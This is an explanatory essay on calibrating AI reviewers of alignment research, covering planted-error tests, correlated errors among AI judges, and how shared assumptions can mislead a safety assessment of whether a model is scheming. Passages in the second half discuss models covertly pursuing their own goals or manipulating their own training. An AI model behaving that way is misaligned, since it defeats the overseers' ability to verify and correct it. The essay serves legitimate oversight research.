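Calibration means counting how often a tier's verdicts turn out to be right. Doing it well takes several kinds of test.

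Planting errors is the easiest way to measure recall and false support, but the test has to be large. If a reviewer supports 7 of 100 faulty claims, its true false support rate could plausibly be from 3% to 14%. With coverage of 78%, the ratio of coverage to false support could be from about 6 to 23. If the reviewer supports 35 of 500 faulty claims, the ratio's range narrows to roughly 8 to 15.

Very high tiers need even more evidence. To get from 60% to 99%, a verdict needs a ratio of 66, which at 80% coverage requires a false support rate of about 1.2%. To show convincingly that its rate is that low, the reviewer would have to judge about 250 faulty claims without supporting any of them. Those claims should come from many different papers, because a reviewer that misreads a paper may get several of its claims wrong at once.

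Experts should judge a random sample of a reviewer's complaints about real papers to estimate how many are correct, because tests with planted errors don't measure this. AI may be able to do some of this work. Kim and colleagues tested this on 908 criticisms, each rated by two scientists. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists about whether a criticism was correct 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

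An AI judge makes its own mistakes, which can swamp a small error rate. Kim and colleagues had to deal with this when they measured how often reviewers raise the same criticism. They had 65,704 pairs of criticisms to compare, so they used GPT-5.4 and tested it on 164 pairs that people had labeled. It recognized 87.1% of the similar pairs (its sensitivity) and 96.8% of the dissimilar ones (its specificity). They then corrected its counts with a standard formula:

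true share = (judge's share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the judge labels 10% of pairs as similar, the corrected estimate is (0.10 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1), or about 8%. Even if no pairs were similar, this judge would label 3.2% of them as similar. Anyone who uses an AI judge to count a reviewer's false "supported" verdicts needs the same kind of correction, because the true rate may be only a few percent.

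An editor can also test a tier on the journal's own papers, for example by randomly choosing 100 past verdicts of "supported, low" and paying for an audit or a recomputation of each. Some of the test papers should be newer than the model's training data, which may include published criticism of older papers. FactReview did about as well on the 66 newest papers in its test (a ratio of nearly 13) as on the others, which is reassuring.

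Calibration has to be redone when the model changes. On a benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from valid human criticisms, GPT-5.2 raised 32% of them and the newer GPT-5.4 raised 27%. GPT-5.4's own criticisms were more often good, so it wasn't simply a worse reviewer. A journal that kept the old error rates after the upgrade would have been wrong about both how many valid criticisms the model missed and how often its own criticisms were bad. The drop from Gemini 3.0 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro was much larger, from 38% to 14% of the human criticisms.

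None of this works for inferences from a safety proxy to safety, because nobody can check a sample of them against known answers. A "supported" verdict on such an inference should therefore come without a probability.

### When two reviewers agree

A second reading could strengthen a verdict with little extra work if the two reviewers' errors are independent. If both reviewers have the same error rates as Direct and both mark a claim as supported, their likelihood ratios multiply to 2.59 × 2.59 = 6.7, which raises the probability that the claim is sound from 60% to 91%.

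If their errors are correlated, the second verdict adds less. When each reviewer supports a share *p* of some group of claims, and the correlation between their verdicts within that group is ρ, the share that both support is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

With ρ = 0.6, both reviewers support 69.7% of the sound claims and 21.3% of the faulty ones. If they were independent, they would both support only 8.8% of the faulty ones. The ratio is 0.697/0.213, or about 3.3, so the probability that a claim they both support is sound is 83%, only about three points higher than after the first reading. With ρ = 0.3, the ratio would be 4.3 and the probability 87%.

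The 0.6 is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured it directly for reviewers of alignment papers. Kim and colleagues found that 21% of the pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers were similar, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. This is a reason to expect correlated errors, but it doesn't measure them, because two excellent reviewers who found the same ten real errors would overlap completely without making any mistakes.

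Better estimates come from studies of AI judges on other tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.56 on a general dataset and 0.60 on a safety dataset. On the general dataset, the judges were right 92% of the time on average, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Ten judges using weaker open models had a correlation of 0.21, so 0.6 is near the top of the measured range.

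Adding more reviewers soon stops helping. A common estimate of how many independent votes *n* judges are worth is

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

With a correlation of ρ = 0.6, two judges are worth 1.25 independent votes, and no number of judges is worth more than 1.67. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges worth about 2.2 votes. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, while those of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli found that shared difficulty, such as sentences ambiguous even to people, explained only a small part of the gap. Cleverer ways of combining the votes hardly helped.

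Choosing models from different companies may or may not reduce the problem. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judges to check product data for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference on their general dataset: 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with a weaker open one reduced the correlation to 0.07. However, a mixed panel of 11 judges was slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone (91.5% against 93.3%), because adding independent votes only helps if those votes are accurate enough.

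A low average correlation can also hide a shared bias. In one experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a group of judges with the same bias caused a growing number of wrong majority decisions. Meanwhile, the correlation among the panel's votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent.

A journal can measure how correlated its own reviewers' errors are by planting faulty claims and counting how many two reviewers both miss. If each reviewer supports 30 of 100 faulty claims and their errors are independent, they should both support about nine. If they both support 21, the correlation is (0.21 − 0.09)/(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.57. Hossain and colleagues needed about 100 trusted examples for their methods and recommend measuring again whenever the judges or the task change.

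Money is often better spent on a different kind of check than on another reading. Two models that read the same paper will both miss a bug that appears only in the code, even if different companies made them.

### From sound papers to a safety assessment

A company that wants to know whether a model is safe has to combine many papers and tests into what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI agents helps produce this assessment for the next one. The assessment estimates the probability that the new model isn't scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a goal of its own. They argue that the estimate could be disastrously wrong even if every paper behind it is sound.

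In their example, agents write ten papers, each with some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Together the papers seem convincing, but all ten may assume the same theory of how AI models come to behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten may be invalid.

Suppose, for illustration, that if the theory is right, each paper's result has a 90% chance of appearing when the model is safe and a 30% chance when it is scheming. Each result then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of the model being safe. Ten independent results would have a combined ratio of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which would raise a 50% probability that the model is safe to 99.998%.

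Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case each result has a 90% chance of appearing whether the model is safe or not. The probability of seeing all ten results is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349, if the model is safe. If it is scheming, the probability is

0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.035.

The ratio is therefore about 10, and the chance that the model is safe is 91%. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would not raise that chance further. Only evidence about the theory itself, or evidence that doesn't depend on the theory, could raise it.

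Bowkis and colleagues describe three sources of such shared doubt: the agents that do the research have the same weights and training, the people who review it have biases in common, and the papers use the same methods and concepts. A shared interpretability technique is easy to spot, but other connections between papers are much harder to find. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, for example, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once.

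Human research has the same weaknesses, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse when AI does the work. Training on human approval tends to remove the errors that people notice and leave the ones they don't. AI agents also make mistakes that a human reviewer may not think to look for. For instance, an agent might reveal to a model that it is being tested by naming a file `scheming_test.py`. Agents can produce far more papers than people can read closely, and some of their arguments may eventually be too difficult for people to follow. In other sciences, later work often corrects such errors, but in alignment research a company might release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

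These reasons are plausible, but they don't establish how often an assessment would be misleading. Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to find out, such as having one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another team try to find them with help from AI agents.

One reply is that much of the work is easier to judge than they suggest. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that a lot of empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Chen and colleagues' experiment, which was judged by a benchmark, gives this some support. The reply is fairly strong for individual results but much weaker for the assessment as a whole, since ten perfectly judged experiments can all depend on the same bad assumption.

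Another reply is that assessors could be cautious and treat papers as a single piece of evidence when they suspect the papers share an assumption. This would prevent much of the overconfidence, at least where assessors have noticed the connection. But they might never become confident enough to release anything.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes treating every unchallenged safety claim as a possible single point of failure, and keeping results provisional until other teams have tried hard to break them. In the ten-paper example, those teams should try to break the theory first, because ten successful replications that all relied on it would still leave a 10% chance that it is wrong.

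### Confidence in a safety case

Engineers in other fields already have to combine many uncertain claims when they write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate the confidence in part of such an argument about cyberattacks. The claim was that a company would detect a new kind of AI-assisted attack and take its model offline within seven days.

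This fragment had only seven components, all of which had to hold. One was evidence that monitoring would detect the attack within a day, and another that the company could take the model offline within a day of deciding to. If the components are independent, their probabilities multiply, so the company would need about 99.3% confidence in each one to be 95% confident in the conclusion (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With the illustrative figures that Barrett and colleagues chose, confidence in the conclusion was only about 20%.

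Even a good automated reviewer's individual verdicts fall well short of that requirement. If each of the seven components were a claim that FactReview had supported, with a 94% chance of being sound, the chance that all seven were sound would be 0.94⁷, or 65%. If each claim had an 80% chance of being sound, it would be 21%.

Multiplying the claims' probabilities can be too pessimistic. If the same competent team runs the monitoring and the shutdown, the two are likely to succeed or fail together, so the chance that both work is higher than the product. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives a safe lower limit. If seven claims each have a 6% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 42%, so the chance that all are sound is at least 58%. This limit holds even if the claims aren't independent, because the chance that at least one fails can never exceed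 the sum of the separate chances. Barrett and colleagues say that this method, like multiplying, assumes independence, which is incorrect.

Correlation therefore helps when every claim in an argument has to be true, but hurts when several lines of evidence are meant to back each other up. Suppose a company has two arguments for the same conclusion, either of which would be enough, and each has an 80% chance of being sound. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 96%. If their failures have a correlation of 0.6, that chance is only 86%. Barrett and colleagues recommend this kind of backup only when the two arguments rely on sufficiently different mechanisms.

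A Bayesian network can represent these connections. It is a diagram of which claims depend on which, with a probability for each combination. Bowkis and colleagues also mention it as a possible remedy. It requires many more numbers than simple multiplication, and it leaves out any connection that nobody has thought of. Barrett and colleagues also tried using AI models instead of a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. That makes the process easier to repeat, but AI judges are correlated, so a panel of them may be worth only one or two independent opinions.

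Simply multiplying the confidence in each claim can also penalize thoroughness. If a team splits one vague claim into five precise ones and admits a little doubt about each, its calculated confidence may fall even though the argument has improved. The developers of the method that Barrett and colleagues used advise caution with absolute numbers and recommend them mainly for less critical systems.

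Looking for specific reasons to doubt the argument, which safety engineers call defeaters, may be more useful than refining the number. For example, if a company has tested its emergency plan successfully, evidence that staff would ignore the plan in a real emergency would undermine the test. Barrett and colleagues want people inside and outside the company to search for defeaters, explicitly trying to break the argument. They cite an outside review of a missile defense system that found a risk of accidental launch. Under their method, a claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, however high its calculated probability.
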